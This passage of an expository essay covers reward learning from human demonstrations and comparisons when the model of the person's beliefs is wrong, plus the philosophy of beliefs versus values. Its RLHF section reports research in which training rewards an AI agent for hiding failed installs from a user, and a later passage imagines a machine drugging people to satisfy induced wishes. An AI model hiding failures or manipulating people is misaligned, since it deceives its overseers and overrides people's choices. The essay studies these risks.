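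$$D \le \frac{2|A|R_{\max}}{(1-\beta)^2}\,\Delta$$

With two actions, rewards of at most 1 and $\beta = 0.9$, the upper bound on $D$ is $400\Delta$. An error of one percentage point in a single chance of success makes $\Delta$ equal to 0.02, which allows $D$ to be as large as 8. For comparison, mistaking someone who chooses an option 73% of the time for someone who tosses a coin gives a divergence of only 0.11. The bound proves that the error disappears as the learner's model of the person's beliefs improves, but it is usually too loose to show how large the error is. A similar bound covers a wrong discount factor.

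Errors in their experiments were much smaller than these worst cases. In simulated grids and in Lunar Lander, the error in the inferred reward rose steadily with the divergence. The researchers also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander and trained a program to imitate them. The players tended not to allow for gravity, and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The learner had to infer the landing pad's position from the imitation program's flights. It began with a model of a near-optimal player, and the researchers gradually mixed in the imitation program itself. As the model improved, the error in the inferred position fell.

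This is encouraging, but the test was easy. The reward had a single unknown number, so an error in one part of it couldn't hide an error in another. And the model improved by moving directly towards the right answer, which researchers can't arrange unless they know that answer.

### Which errors are harmless

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) work out exactly which errors in the assumed model still let a learner infer an adequate reward function. Under their strictest test, a learner with unlimited data must infer a reward function that ranks all policies in the same order as the true one.

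A softmax model passes this test if and only if the person is also a softmax chooser, though possibly with a different noise level. A wrong noise level only rescales the inferred rewards, which doesn't affect the ranking. A weaker test requires only that the two reward functions have the same best policies. One version of the softmax model, in which people expect to choose perfectly from the next step on, passes the weaker test for anyone who takes every action some of the time but the best ones most often. A model that assumes perfect choices fails if it is wrong about the person in any way.

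None of these models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong dynamics. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) found that the learned reward is not guaranteed to rank policies in a similar way even when such an error is small. They had supposed in 2022 that it would.

The distance between two reward functions is measured by removing potential shaping and anything else that doesn't affect how they rank policies, rescaling both functions to the same size, and comparing the results. The distance is 0 if the two functions rank all policies identically and 1 if one ranking is the reverse of the other.

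Their general condition applies to any model, including softmax, in which two reward functions produce the same policy only if the distance between them is zero. Such a model keeps the error within $\epsilon$ if and only if the person's planner has the form

$$g(R) = f(t(R))$$

where $t$ changes each reward function by a distance of at most $\epsilon$. In other words, the person must behave exactly as the model would with a slightly different reward function. The learner then recovers $t(R)$, which is close enough. Someone who chooses by softmax but exaggerates the price of a pill a little meets this condition.

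A wrong discount factor or wrong dynamics does not meet it. However small the error, these models can't guarantee a distance below 0.5. The formula for recovering rewards helps to explain why. Let $\hat B$ be the dynamics that the learner thinks the person believes in. If the learner has the right state values $V$, its error in the reward is

$$\hat r(s,a) - r(s,a) = \beta \sum_{s'} \big[B(s'|s,a) - \hat B(s'|s,a)\big]\,V(s')$$

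State values multiply the error in the beliefs, and they can be far larger than the differences in value between actions that determine the person's choices.

Suppose an operation raises a patient's chance of recovery by ten percentage points, and the patient knows this. Recovery is worth 1,000 to them after discounting, and the operation's pain and expense amount to a loss of 99. Having the operation is better than refusing it by 1, so with $\sigma = 1$ they accept it 73% of the time. A learner that wrongly assumes the patient expects a gain of 11 points will infer a loss of 109 from the same choices. A helper that combined this loss with the true gain of ten points would find the operation worse than refusing it by 9 and advise against it. If the helper also used the wrong figure of 11 points, the two errors would cancel and its advice would be right.

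### Why these findings seem to disagree

Chan and colleagues found that assuming a wrong model of a person can be worse than having no observations, while Hong and colleagues found that errors in the inferred reward stay in proportion to errors in the model. Much of the difference comes from the size of the model errors they studied. Chan and colleagues assumed softmax choice for people with strong biases of another type, so the model's predictions were far from what they did. Both teams found that the learner did fairly well when it assumed the right type of model with a slightly wrong parameter.

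They also scored the learner differently. Log loss heavily penalises a learner that is confident in the wrong candidate, even if that candidate is close to the true one. Squared distance penalises such a near miss only slightly.

Hong and colleagues' result conflicts with Skalse and Abate's mainly because the two allow different reward functions. Hong and colleagues limit the size of rewards and assume that choices always respond to them by at least some minimum amount. Skalse and Abate allow rewards of any size, including cases where large costs and benefits almost cancel. If recovery were worth only 10 to the patient and the operation cost nothing, the same mistake about beliefs would make the learner put the operation's cost at 0.1, and the helper would still recommend the operation.

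How we measure the distance between two reward functions matters too. Someone who values recovery at 0.01 and someone who values it at $-0.01$ are almost identical by squared distance, but they want opposite things. If a pill raises the chance of recovery by 0.2, the first takes it 50.05% of the time and the second 49.95%. Skalse and Abate prove that no model in which behaviour changes smoothly with the reward can rule out a reversal like this, however small the error in the observed policy. The proof needs only people who are nearly indifferent, so the theorem doesn't imply that a small error would reverse the inferred wishes of someone who cares a great deal.

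Skalse and Abate also object that Hong and colleagues assume a unique best-fitting reward function, which real problems rarely have, and don't establish when strong log-concavity holds. Hong and colleagues acknowledge both limitations. So a nearly correct model is safe if rewards are moderate and choices respond clearly to them. Neither team shows how often human decisions meet these conditions.

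### Predictions that every fitting reward shares

A learner can avoid some of these risks by asking only questions whose answers don't depend on which reward function it picks. When the dynamics are known and the person chooses by softmax, the reward functions that fit the policy differ by potential shaping, and some predictions are the same for all of them.

Suppose an ill person takes drug A 50% of the time, drug B 30% and nothing 20%. Their chance of waking up well is 60% after drug A, 50% after drug B and 30% after nothing. Someone who is well stays well 90% of the time. The discount factor is 0.9 and $\sigma$ is 1. Using the log-policy as the reward function fits this behaviour and makes being well worth no more than being ill, but another reward function fits equally well and makes being well worth 10 more.

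One result that is the same under both reward functions is the difference in value between two policies in the same world. Van der Laan and colleagues prove that shaping changes the value of every policy by the same amount. For a person who starts out ill, always taking drug B is worse than their current habits by about 0.56 under either reward function. This comparison leaves out the term that makes choices look random, which is an entropy bonus or, in the economists' version, passing tastes.

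Another question is what happens when an option disappears, such as when a hospital withdraws a treatment. The third row of the table shows a question whose answer is not shared.

| Share of ill people taking drug B | Log-policy | Being well worth 10 more |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 30% | 30% |
| After drug A is withdrawn | 65% | 65% |
| After drug B improves, curing 70% | 30% | 68% |

Rescaling the original frequencies would give 60% after the withdrawal. The true figure is 65%, because losing drug A makes future illness worse, which gives the person more reason to recover now.

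If drug B improves, the dynamics change, so the answer depends on how much the person values being well. The same problem arises if the person's patience changes, because the log-policy predicts the same behaviour for every discount factor.

Kalouptsidi and colleagues studied the same question in economics in 2021. In a passage that Rawat and Rust quote, they describe their findings as a "call for caution while leaving room for optimism".

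Even the shared answers require the person to have rational expectations. Someone who thinks neither drug works better than taking nothing would switch to drug B 60% of the time after drug A is withdrawn, because they wouldn't expect losing drug A to affect their health. False beliefs also make comparisons of policies unreliable, because shaping no longer cancels out when the person's believed dynamics differ from the true ones.

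### Acting on a set of rewards

When the answers differ, a learner can keep every reward function that fits the evidence and check whether they all support the same decision. Suppose it knows only that being well is worth between 0 and 10 more than being ill. It can predict that between 30% and 68% of ill people will take the improved drug B. That range is too wide for ordering stock, but the learner can still decide whether to offer the improvement for free, because the offer makes no one worse off under any reward function in the set.

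If the improved drug also had a side effect that made each dose worth 1 less to the person, the members of the set would no longer all imply the same choice. The extra 20 percentage points would be worth the side effect only if being well were worth more than about 5.6. The learner could then look only for evidence about how much being well is worth, for example by asking people or watching them choose between known outcomes.

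Sometimes the learner has to act before it can get such evidence. Choosing the action with the best worst case, as some causal imitation methods do, offers little protection if the remaining candidates include a reward function and its opposite, because no policy can then guarantee regret below half of the greatest possible amount.

If the person isn't a softmax chooser, as the model assumes, every reward function in the set may be wrong. A learner could include reward functions that fit the person's behavior under several plausible planners, but if it allowed every planner, it would have to allow every reward function too.

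A short list of planners can still be useful. In the grid with a near reward and a far one, a softmax model implies that the near reward is almost as good as the far one, or better. A model of someone who looks four steps ahead implies nothing about the far reward. A helper that kept both models would have a reason to ask which reward the person prefers before fetching either.

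## Learning from comparisons when the judge may be mistaken

Most AI developers now use comparisons rather than demonstrations to learn what people want. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which companies have used to train ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, a person looks at two outputs and picks the better one. A learner fits a reward function to many of these choices, and the developer trains the AI system to earn as much of that reward as possible. The person judges behaviour instead of producing it, but their judgements still depend on both their values and their beliefs.

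Learners usually connect choices to rewards with the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It is the softmax rule with two options. If $y_1 \succ y_0$ means that the judge prefers output $y_1$ to output $y_0$, then

$$\log \frac{P(y_1 \succ y_0)}{P(y_0 \succ y_1)} = \frac{r(y_1) - r(y_0)}{\sigma}$$

If the model is right and the learner knows $\sigma$, unlimited comparisons determine the rewards of all the outputs up to a constant.

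The Bradley–Terry model has no term for what the judge believes about the outputs. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early experiment in which people judged videos of a simulated robot hand learning to grasp a ball. They sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because they thought the hand was holding it. A learner using the model would treat their approval as evidence that people value a hand in front of a ball.

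### When the judge sees only part of what happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, add the judge's beliefs to the model. Let $h$ be the complete history of what happened and $G(h)$ its return, the discounted sum of its rewards. The judge sees only an observation $o$, such as a log file, and gives each possible history a probability $b(h|o)$. These beliefs are about what has already happened, unlike the believed dynamics $B$, which are about what an action will do. The judge compares expected returns:

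$$\log \frac{P(o_1 \succ o_0)}{P(o_0 \succ o_1)} = \frac{1}{\sigma}\Big[\sum_h b(h|o_1)\,G(h) - \sum_h b(h|o_0)\,G(h)\Big]$$

A learner that assumes the judge saw everything will learn the apparent return instead of the true one. Training then favours whatever looks best to the judge.

Lang and colleagues prove that learning from comparisons can go wrong in two ways, provided that each history always produces the same observation. A policy's apparent return minus its true return equals the judge's average overestimate minus their average underestimate. If training produces a policy that looks better than the best policy but is worse, this difference must be larger for the trained policy. The judge must therefore overestimate the trained policy's return more than they do the best policy's, or underestimate it less. Lang and colleagues call the first case deceptive inflation and the second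 overjustification. They compare overjustification to a PhD student who spends a weekly meeting describing last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

In the paper's main example, an AI agent installs graphics drivers, which is worth 1 to the user. It can then try to install CUDA, a software package that needs those drivers. Success adds 10 and failure subtracts 5. If the agent suppresses error messages, failure subtracts 6 instead, because the user dislikes hidden failures. The log shows a successful CUDA install whether or not the agent suppresses errors. If the log ends after the drivers, the user can't tell whether the agent stopped there or hid a failure.

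| | True value, 50% chance of success | Apparent value, user suspects a hidden failure at 50% | True value, 10% chance of success | Apparent value, user suspects a hidden failure at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after the drivers | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Try CUDA and log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Try CUDA and hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

When the chance of success is 50%, the agent should try CUDA and log any errors. But training favours hiding errors, because that looks best to the user. A hidden failure has a true return of $-5$, but the user expects $-2$ because they think the agent may simply have stopped. This incentive disappears only if the user puts the chance of a hidden failure above five sixths.

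When success is unlikely, the agent should stop after installing the drivers. But a very suspicious user takes the short log as a sign of a hidden failure, so training favours continuing with an attempt that will probably fail where the user can see it.

Neither problem arises if the judge knows the agent's policy and the true dynamics, and reasons perfectly from them. Such a judge may be wrong about a particular log but is right on average, so the policy's apparent value equals its true value. Lang and colleagues consider this assumption, a form of rational expectations, unrealistic.

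### What remains unknown when the beliefs are known

A learner that knows $b$ exactly can do better, but it may still not find the true return function. Lang and colleagues prove that two return functions produce the same comparisons if and only if they differ by a constant plus some function $G'$ that satisfies

$$\sum_h b(h|o)\,G'(h) = 0 \quad \text{for every observation } o$$

$G'$ must also be a return function that some reward function could produce.

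In the CUDA example, a success leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors. Suppose the user considers the two cases equally likely. If we add 10 to the reward for success when the agent suppressed errors and subtract 10 from the reward for success when it didn't, the user's comparisons stay the same. The learner therefore can't rule out that the first is worth 20 and the second nothing. With a 50% chance of success, hiding errors would then be worth 8 and logging them $-1.5$. This ambiguity can change which policy is best even when the dynamics stay the same, which potential shaping never does.

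Another of their examples has no such ambiguity. An agent can install the NumPy package without logging its success, so the user can't distinguish a quiet success from no attempt. But the user's other comparisons determine the return from no attempt, so the learner can subtract its share from the user's expected return to find the return from a quiet success.

Lang and colleagues tested both kinds of learner on simulated judges in four cases. The ordinary learner chose a suboptimal policy every time. The learner that knew the judges' beliefs found the best policy in three cases. In one of those three it was lucky, because the comparisons left the return function ambiguous. In the fourth case, the remaining ambiguity led it to hide errors.

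They also prove that when no ambiguity remains, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred return. But someone still has to specify those beliefs, and people don't form probabilities over every possible history of a complicated system.

### Beliefs about features

Lang and Forré suggest that judges think in terms of features, such as whether a program is simple or has a security flaw. Let $f_i(h)$ be how strongly feature $i$ is present in history $h$, $\hat f_i(o)$ how strongly the judge believes it is present after seeing $o$, and $w_i$ how much the judge values it. The true return and the judge's score are then

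$$G(h) = \sum_i f_i(h)\,w_i, \qquad \text{score}(o) = \sum_i \hat f_i(o)\,w_i$$

If the learner knows both the true features $f$ and the features the judge believes are present, $\hat f$, it can solve for the values using the judge's scores and then apply them to the true features. It can always recover the true return if every history's true features are a weighted combination of the features the judge believed were present in various observations.

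A learner can infer what a judge values even when the judge makes mistakes. Suppose two equally good programs have the same security flaw, and the judge notices it in only one. The judge gives that program $-7$ and the other 3. A learner that knows what the judge noticed infers that the flaw lowers a program's value by 10, and corrects the second score to $-7$. But if the judge never notices this kind of flaw, the learner can't tell from the scores how it affects a program's value, and even a return function that rewards security flaws would fit them. The judge therefore needs to notice each kind of flaw some of the time, but not every instance.

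Nobody has a complete list of the features people care about, so Lang and Forré propose using the internal activations of a capable AI model instead. Other researchers have found that such models represent many human concepts in a form that a weighted sum can extract. A second version of the model would supply the judge's believed features. Developers might create it by instructing the model to think like a typical evaluator, or by using an earlier and less capable version. The learner would fit the values using the second version, then apply them using the first.

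Lang and Forré haven't tested this proposal, and they call imitating the judge's beliefs its most speculative part. A model can write what a mistaken person would write while its activations still distinguish true statements from false ones. The learner would then wrongly attribute that knowledge to the judge. The problem is simpler when the judge only lacks information that nobody could infer from the observation, because developers can train the reward model on just what the judge saw instead of the full history.

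### When the judge overlooks a difference

Judges may have all the information in front of them and still miss something important. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, adapts the idea of rational inattention to comparisons. If $\ell_{ij}$ is the log-odds that the judge picks output $i$ over output $j$, then

$$\ell_{ij} = \eta_{ij} + \alpha_{ij}(v_i - v_j), \qquad \alpha_{ij} \ge 0$$

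Here $v_i$ is the value the judge would give output $i$ after considering everything relevant. The attention $\alpha_{ij}$ is how strongly the difference in value affects the choice, and the default $\eta_{ij}$ covers habits such as preferring whichever output comes first.

Xing's Proposition 3 is that comparisons alone can't separate the three. For any values $v$ and any attention levels $\alpha$, the defaults

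$$\eta_{ij} = \ell_{ij} - \alpha_{ij}(v_i - v_j)$$

fit the data exactly. Suppose the judge picks one answer over another 60% of the time, so the log-odds are 0.4. The answer might be better by 0.4, with an attention of 1. It might be better by 4, with an attention of 0.1. Or it might be worse by 4, with the same low attention and a default of 0.8 in its favour. Attention multiplies value here just as the believed chance of recovery did for the pill-taker.

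Even if we rule out defaults, any values that agree with the majority's choice in every pair still fit the comparisons, as long as attention can differ from pair to pair. An even split between two answers could mean that they are about equally good, or that one has a serious fault that is hard to see.

Uneven attention can also make the Bradley–Terry model rank outputs in the wrong order. Suppose outputs A, B and C are worth 2, 1 and 0. Judges prefer A to B and A to C with log-odds of 0.1 each, and B to C with log-odds of 0.5 because that difference is easy to see. The majority is right about every pair. But the model requires the log-odds for A over C to equal the sum of the other two, which is 0.6. The best compromise spreads the discrepancy of 0.5 evenly over the three pairs, which puts A above C by 0.27 and B above C by 0.33, so B ranks first.

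More comparisons of the same kind would not correct this ranking. Even a learner that knows the attention level needs many more comparisons when attention is low. The information in each comparison scales with the square of attention, so at a tenth of the attention, the learner needs about 100 times as many comparisons to find out which output is better.

Xing looked for such inconsistencies in 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from different language models. About 4.2% of the variation in log-odds was circular, meaning that no set of scores could reproduce it. The amount expected from chance was 2.5%. The difference was statistically significant but small, and it weakened when Xing counted ties as half wins. Uneven attention could explain it, but so could pooling votes from people who had different tastes and asked different questions.

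### Judging rewards or decisions

When a comparison covers only part of a task, the judge may also think about what will happen next. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, give an example with two clips of a speeding car. In one, the car is heading for a brick wall but hasn't hit it when the clip ends. In the other, the car avoids a crash but gets scraped. The usual model, which adds up the rewards within each clip, predicts that the judge will prefer the first, because the scrape lowers the second clip's total and the first clip ends before any damage occurs.

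Knox and colleagues propose that people compare regret instead, which is how much worse the actions in a clip are than the best ones available:

$$\text{regret} = \sum_t \big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big]$$

$V^*$ and $Q^*$ are the values of states and actions, assuming the best choices are made afterward. The log-odds of preferring the first clip equal the second clip's regret minus the first's, so the clip in which the car escapes the crash is now more likely to be preferred.

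In this model, a judge's preference between clips depends partly on what the judge believes will happen next. In the example of two rooms joined by a door, one clip shows a person staying in room A for a reward of 0.1, and the other ends just as the person pushes the door, for a reward of 0. A judge who knows that the door works values pushing 0.8 more than staying and, with $\sigma = 1$, prefers the pushing clip 69% of the time. A judge who thinks the door is broken values pushing 0.1 less than staying and prefers that clip 47.5% of the time, as does a judge who just adds up the rewards in each clip. Comparisons of these clips therefore can't distinguish a judge with a false belief about the door from one who ignores the future.

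A learner can also go wrong by assuming the wrong rule for how judges compare options. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) studies what happens when judges compare regret but the learner assumes they add up rewards. In the door example, this learner would conclude from the first judge's answers that pushing has an immediate reward 0.8 higher than staying. A robot using that reward would keep pushing after the door broke, as it would with the shaped reward.

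Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons based on regret determine which policies are best, while comparisons of summed reward sometimes don't. For example, suppose each step towards a goal has a reward of $-1$, and reaching the goal ends the task. Adding 2 to each step's reward doesn't change how clips of equal length compare, but it makes avoiding the goal the best policy.

They also asked people recruited online to compare clips of a simulated delivery vehicle. The regret model predicted these people's choices better than the summed-reward model and led to policies that better matched the task's true reward function. But the proof and the model assume that judges can recognise the best action, which requires roughly correct beliefs about the dynamics. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that this is less likely where judges lack expertise.

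### Collecting feedback that separates beliefs from values

The most direct way to correct judges' false beliefs about what happened is to show them what happened. If the log in the CUDA example always recorded suppressed errors, judges would value hiding errors at its true value of 3 and prefer logging them openly, which is worth 3.5. When checking full records every time is impractical, developers can combine a few thorough evaluations with many less thorough ones.

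However, showing people how a decision turned out can let luck affect their judgment of it. Someone who buys a lottery ticket and wins may look wise. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, and that training or how researchers ask the question can influence which they judge. To learn how people value a risky decision, a researcher could show them the possible outcomes and their probabilities instead of the actual outcome.

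A learner could also ask about beliefs and values separately. The user in the CUDA example could say how likely a hidden failure is, then compare an agent that stopped with one that hid a failure. The first answer shows how to interpret the user's other comparisons, and the second reveals the user's values without depending on their guess about the log. As with surveys of expectations, this works only if people report the beliefs they act on. Neither Lang and colleagues nor Xing tried it with human judges.

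Judges can also get help noticing faults. Lang and Forré cite a 2022 study by Saunders and colleagues in which criticisms written by an AI model helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed in summaries. Developers could also ask the AI system what the judge can't see, but they would need a way to tell whether its answers were true.

Xing recommends recording how long judges take, and used data from an existing experiment to measure how much information this adds. In 31,854 trials, 25 participants decided which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. A single choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer but only 0.0001 bits about the size of the difference, while response time carried 0.035 bits about the size. Participants took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest.

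The experiment also tracked where participants looked. An extra second spent looking at one bar rather than the other was associated with a 0.91 increase in the log-odds of choosing it, about the same as one step of real difference between the bars. But people may also look longer at a bar because they are already inclined to choose it.

These results come from a task in which large differences were easy to see. A judge comparing two essays might take a long time because the essays are equally good, or because one has an error that is hard to find. A judge who doesn't suspect an error might choose quickly and miss it.

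## Whether a person's beliefs and values are separate things at all

All the methods so far look for the right way to break a person's behaviour down into beliefs and values, which makes sense only if there is one. Philosophers disagree about whether beliefs and desires are real parts of a mind or a useful way of describing it. A learner could in principle find real parts by looking inside the person, but if beliefs and desires are only a way of describing people, someone has to decide which description to use.

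### Causes, interpretations and choices

Most people would say that there is a plain fact about whether the pill-taker believes the pill works. Representationalism supports this view, since it holds that to believe the pill works is to have something in the mind that represents it as working. *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective* (2022) calls representationalism probably the dominant model of belief in recent academic philosophy.

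If such representations exist, they can cause behaviour. *Propositional Attitudes* distinguishes explanations that only make an action look reasonable from those that also give its cause, and cites a 1963 paper by Donald Davidson for the causal view. Believing the pill works and enjoying the routine would each make it reasonable to take the pill. But if beliefs and desires are causes, there is also a fact about which of the two reasons led the person to take it.

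In *Dispositionalism vs. Representationalism* (2022), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel prefers a rival view, on which believing that there is beer in the fridge means being disposed to act and react as a believer would. You would go to the fridge if you wanted a beer, and you would be surprised to find none. The first disposition depends on a desire, so it brings back the trade-off between beliefs and desires. The second could help a learner, because someone who expects the broken door to open will be surprised when it stays shut, while someone who just likes pushing doors will not. The learner would still have to know what surprise looks like and when people hide it.

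The philosopher Daniel Dennett treats beliefs and desires as part of a strategy for predicting behaviour, which he calls the intentional stance. You assume something is a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its position, and predict that it will act accordingly. This works well for a program that plays Go, though physics works better for planets. Dennett thinks the patterns in behaviour that make the strategy work are real. But if two very different sets of beliefs and desires explain the behaviour equally well, he thinks there is no fact about which is right.

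Armstrong (2019), in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, applies this idea to preferences. Dennett wants to predict behaviour, but Armstrong wants to know what would satisfy the person. Armstrong argues that a person's preferences seem like facts about the world only because people share a capacity for empathy. Similarly, "Thor is angry" seems a simple explanation of lightning to anyone who already understands anger, but it is far more complicated than electromagnetism.

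On a third view, choosing how to divide a person's tendencies into beliefs and values is partly a decision about which of those tendencies to honour. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) supports this by challenging the assumption that a reward function can represent what people value. Some values have no common scale, and people partly construct their preferences as they go. Suppose someone has to choose between a better job and living near their parents, and only starts to form a preference when they think about it. A helper trying to discover that preference may influence it by choosing which consideration to raise first.

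### Two reasons to call

Armstrong and Mindermann use a hand of poker to show what looking inside a person could add. Alice holds two kings, and the five shared cards are a seven, two tens, a queen and a king, so she has a full house. Bob can beat her only with the other two tens, one of the 990 hands he could hold, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice could fold, but she calls, which ends the hand and pays the winner.

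Alice's call fits two explanations. She may want the money and judge from the cards that she will win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and judge from his confidence that she will lose. In this situation, the reward functions in the two explanations are exact opposites.

Now suppose we can read the procedure she follows. It calculates a number $P$, either from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, and compares it with one half. Suppose $P$ is 0.999 if calculated from the cards and 0.2 if calculated from Bob's behaviour.

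| | $P$ comes from the cards | $P$ comes from Bob's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Call if $P$ is above one half | calls | folds |
| Call if $P$ is below one half | folds | calls |

If $P$ is Alice's estimate of her chance of winning, she is trying to win if she uses a procedure in the top row and trying to lose if she uses one in the bottom row. Two of the four procedures lead her to call, and we can learn why she called by reading the one she uses.

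This conclusion depends on what $P$ means. When $P$ comes from the cards, it rises as Alice's hand improves, so it is hard to interpret as anything but the strength of her hand. When it comes from Bob's behaviour, we know only that it falls as he looks more confident. If Alice thinks Bob is bluffing, a low $P$ means that she expects him to have a weak hand. The procedure at the bottom right then calls because she expects to win. Changing the meaning of $P$ has reversed both her belief and her goal.

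*Figuring out what Alice wants, part II* suggests evidence that would help settle what the number means. The number might move in the right direction after Bob shows his cards, or it might also depend on Alice's cards and rise when they are better.

A variable can represent something even when it does so inaccurately. In the game Codenames, Bob gives the clue "aquatic" for the word "dolphin", and Alice picks "New York". Her map of how Bob associates words is wrong, and it gets worse each time she updates it. Taken alone, the map would be consistent with Alice trying to lose. But if it belongs to a larger model that she uses whenever she sees or thinks about Bob, it makes more sense to say that she is trying to understand him and failing.

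In real life we would also watch what Alice did in other situations, such as after glimpsing Bob's cards. *Figuring out what Alice wants* accepts that this would normally tell us what she wants, but only because we assume a lot about people. There could be an Alice who wants Bob yet behaves in every situation exactly like someone who wants money, and we dismiss that possibility because it doesn't fit our idea of how people work.

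### What a complete model of the brain would leave open

In a discussion of Armstrong's *Learning human preferences* (2020), the researcher Steven Byrnes asked whether a perfect model of the human brain would help. Armstrong replied by distinguishing three levels of knowledge. Black-box knowledge covers an agent's policy, meaning what it would do in every situation. White-box knowledge covers the algorithm that produces the policy. Structured white-box knowledge also covers which parts of the algorithm are beliefs, which are preferences, and so on.

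Many algorithms can produce the same policy, and many ways of labeling parts as beliefs or values can fit the same algorithm. A perfect brain model would identify the algorithm but not the labels. Suppose that two parts of a brain both change with experience and both influence the part that selects actions. A wiring diagram doesn't show which of them holds the beliefs. We could assume that preferences change more slowly than beliefs. For example, someone who takes an umbrella after hearing the forecast has changed their mind about the rain but still dislikes getting wet. Each further assumption of this kind rules out more labels.

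Perhaps no part of the brain can be labeled "preferences". One reader suggested that preferences might be a function of many parts at once, which observers calculate but the brain never does. Another reader replied with the example of ice hockey, where the teams switch ends for the second period. An observer who knows what each team is trying to do has to change only one thing in their description to predict what happens next.

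The hockey example is a good argument that preferences can be more than a convenient fiction. If we can change one part of a mechanism, leave the rest alone and predict the result, the division corresponds to something in the mechanism. Alice's procedure passes this test, because showing her Bob's cards would change her estimate but not the rule that uses it. Theorems that recover a competent agent's model of the world from its choices take the agent's goal as given, so they don't show whether people pass the test too. Armstrong points out that the brain often reuses the same machinery for different purposes, as when moral feelings about purity draw on disgust.

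### Assumptions that observation cannot supply

Armstrong's *Normative assumptions* defines a normative assumption as one that distinguishes between two decompositions that produce the same policy. Because no observation can confirm such an assumption, the post treats it as part of the definition of a person's reward function, rather than as a way to discover that function.

Suppose someone has an equal chance of receiving a sword or an iPhone. They say they are happy if they get the sword and unhappy if they get the phone. Let $\alpha$ be how much more they value the sword than the phone. Let $x$ be how much they value saying "happy" rather than "unhappy" after getting the sword, and $y$ the same after getting the phone. A rational person behaves this way whenever

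$$x \ge 0 \quad \text{and} \quad y \le 0$$

$\alpha$ can have any value, because they had no say in which gift they got. If we assume that expressions of regret are sincere, then $\alpha$ is not negative.

Even then, the person might want the sword, want to hide this, and fail completely at lying. Watching whether they try to get a sword next time would make this explanation less plausible, but someone could be rational about getting gifts and irrational about discussing them. Ruling that out requires a preference for simpler planners, which becomes useful once the assumption about regret is in place.

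That assumption has exceptions. People praise presents they dislike when a beloved relative is listening, and someone who regrets every choice reveals nothing by regretting this one. Regret can also be about different things. In a review of Paddy McQueen's book *Regret*, Lewis (2025) explains that McQueen uses the word to mean a painful feeling of self-reproach for having made a mistake. That feeling is evidence about the planner, whereas disappointment with a phone is evidence about the reward function.

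Armstrong's second post on the subject, also called *Normative assumptions*, discusses why we call some behaviour biased. In the usual anchoring experiment, an irrelevant number shifts people's offers. In a hypothetical second version, the seller compliments some buyers and insults others, and this shifts their offers by the same amount. In a third, the seller also broadcasts the whole exchange to the world. Armstrong would call the first shift a bias and the third perfectly rational, with the second somewhere in between. The buyers' behaviour is the same each time, so whether we call it biased depends on what we think should matter to them.

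Logic alone doesn't settle such cases. Economists often demonstrate irrationality with a money pump, a series of trades that leaves someone with what they started with but less money. A commenter on the post noted that making these trades could be rational for someone who enjoys trading, just as paying for any other entertainment is.

Which tendencies count matters even more when a helper can change them. Armstrong and Mindermann consider a machine that can override someone's behaviour, for example with manipulative propaganda or drugs. Suppose a person's present life scores 0.50 a day on the reward function that the machine thinks is theirs. A drug would make them devote themselves to watching a screen, which scores 0.49 on that reward function and 1 on the drugged person's new wishes. If the machine thinks there is a 5% chance that the new wishes are genuine, it expects the drug to produce

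$$0.05 \times 1 + 0.95 \times 0.49 = 0.5155$$

This is more than 0.50, so a machine that maximises expected reward would give them the drug. Preventing this requires assuming that wishes created this way don't count. Armstrong and Mindermann propose calling an action an override if it leads people to behave in ways that score badly on their original reward function. But they admit that their definition doesn't capture ideas such as self-determination, so it would also treat leaving people to make their ordinary mistakes as an override.

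### Whether a learner could pick up our shared judgements

People largely agree on these judgements. For example, most of us can tell when someone is angry or too drunk to think clearly. *Figuring out what Alice wants* therefore calls the problem of learning values "impossible in theory, but doable in practice". A learner could extract the assumptions that people already use instead of deriving the right ones from first principles.

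The agreement has limits. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1983 study in which reordering the questions changed how people assessed their own values. A critic in the comments objected that people's assumptions about each other are just as hard to identify as their preferences. Armstrong agreed that the assumptions are no easier to identify, but thought neuroscience could help with both by finding the models people form of a situation and the outcomes they mark as better or worse. The critic replied that when you imagine what a friend wants, your brain contains the friend's preferences as well as your own, so a learner would need to tell them apart.

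Speech and writing are a more accessible source. *Learning human preferences* describes an optimistic scenario in which programmers label a few examples, such as a case of anchoring as a bias, and the learner can then draw on everything people have written about minds, from psychology papers to novels. Without those labels, a learner could predict every word of a psychology paper and still treat it like a dishonest politician's speech, which serves the speaker's purposes but doesn't reliably show what the speaker thinks.

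But understanding such writing already takes some understanding of people. Armstrong's example is a saying attributed to Herodotus, that civil strife is as much worse than war as war is worse than peace. Readers don't take this as a precise measurement. They might ask whether Herodotus really said it and which wars he had in mind, and they use what they know about people to interpret the answers. Labelling some statements as lies doesn't avoid the problem, because the labels are also statements that people make.

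Language models have since learned much of this from text. They can explain why anchoring is a bias and why a politician might be insincere, which favours the optimistic scenario for familiar cases. But developers who use a model's judgements to define what people value still make the normative assumption that what people usually write about mistakes is the right standard. In the pessimistic scenario, the learner's categories match ours on the labelled examples but differ from ours on other cases. A learner could easily misclassify anchoring, which Armstrong has argued is formally very close to a taste.

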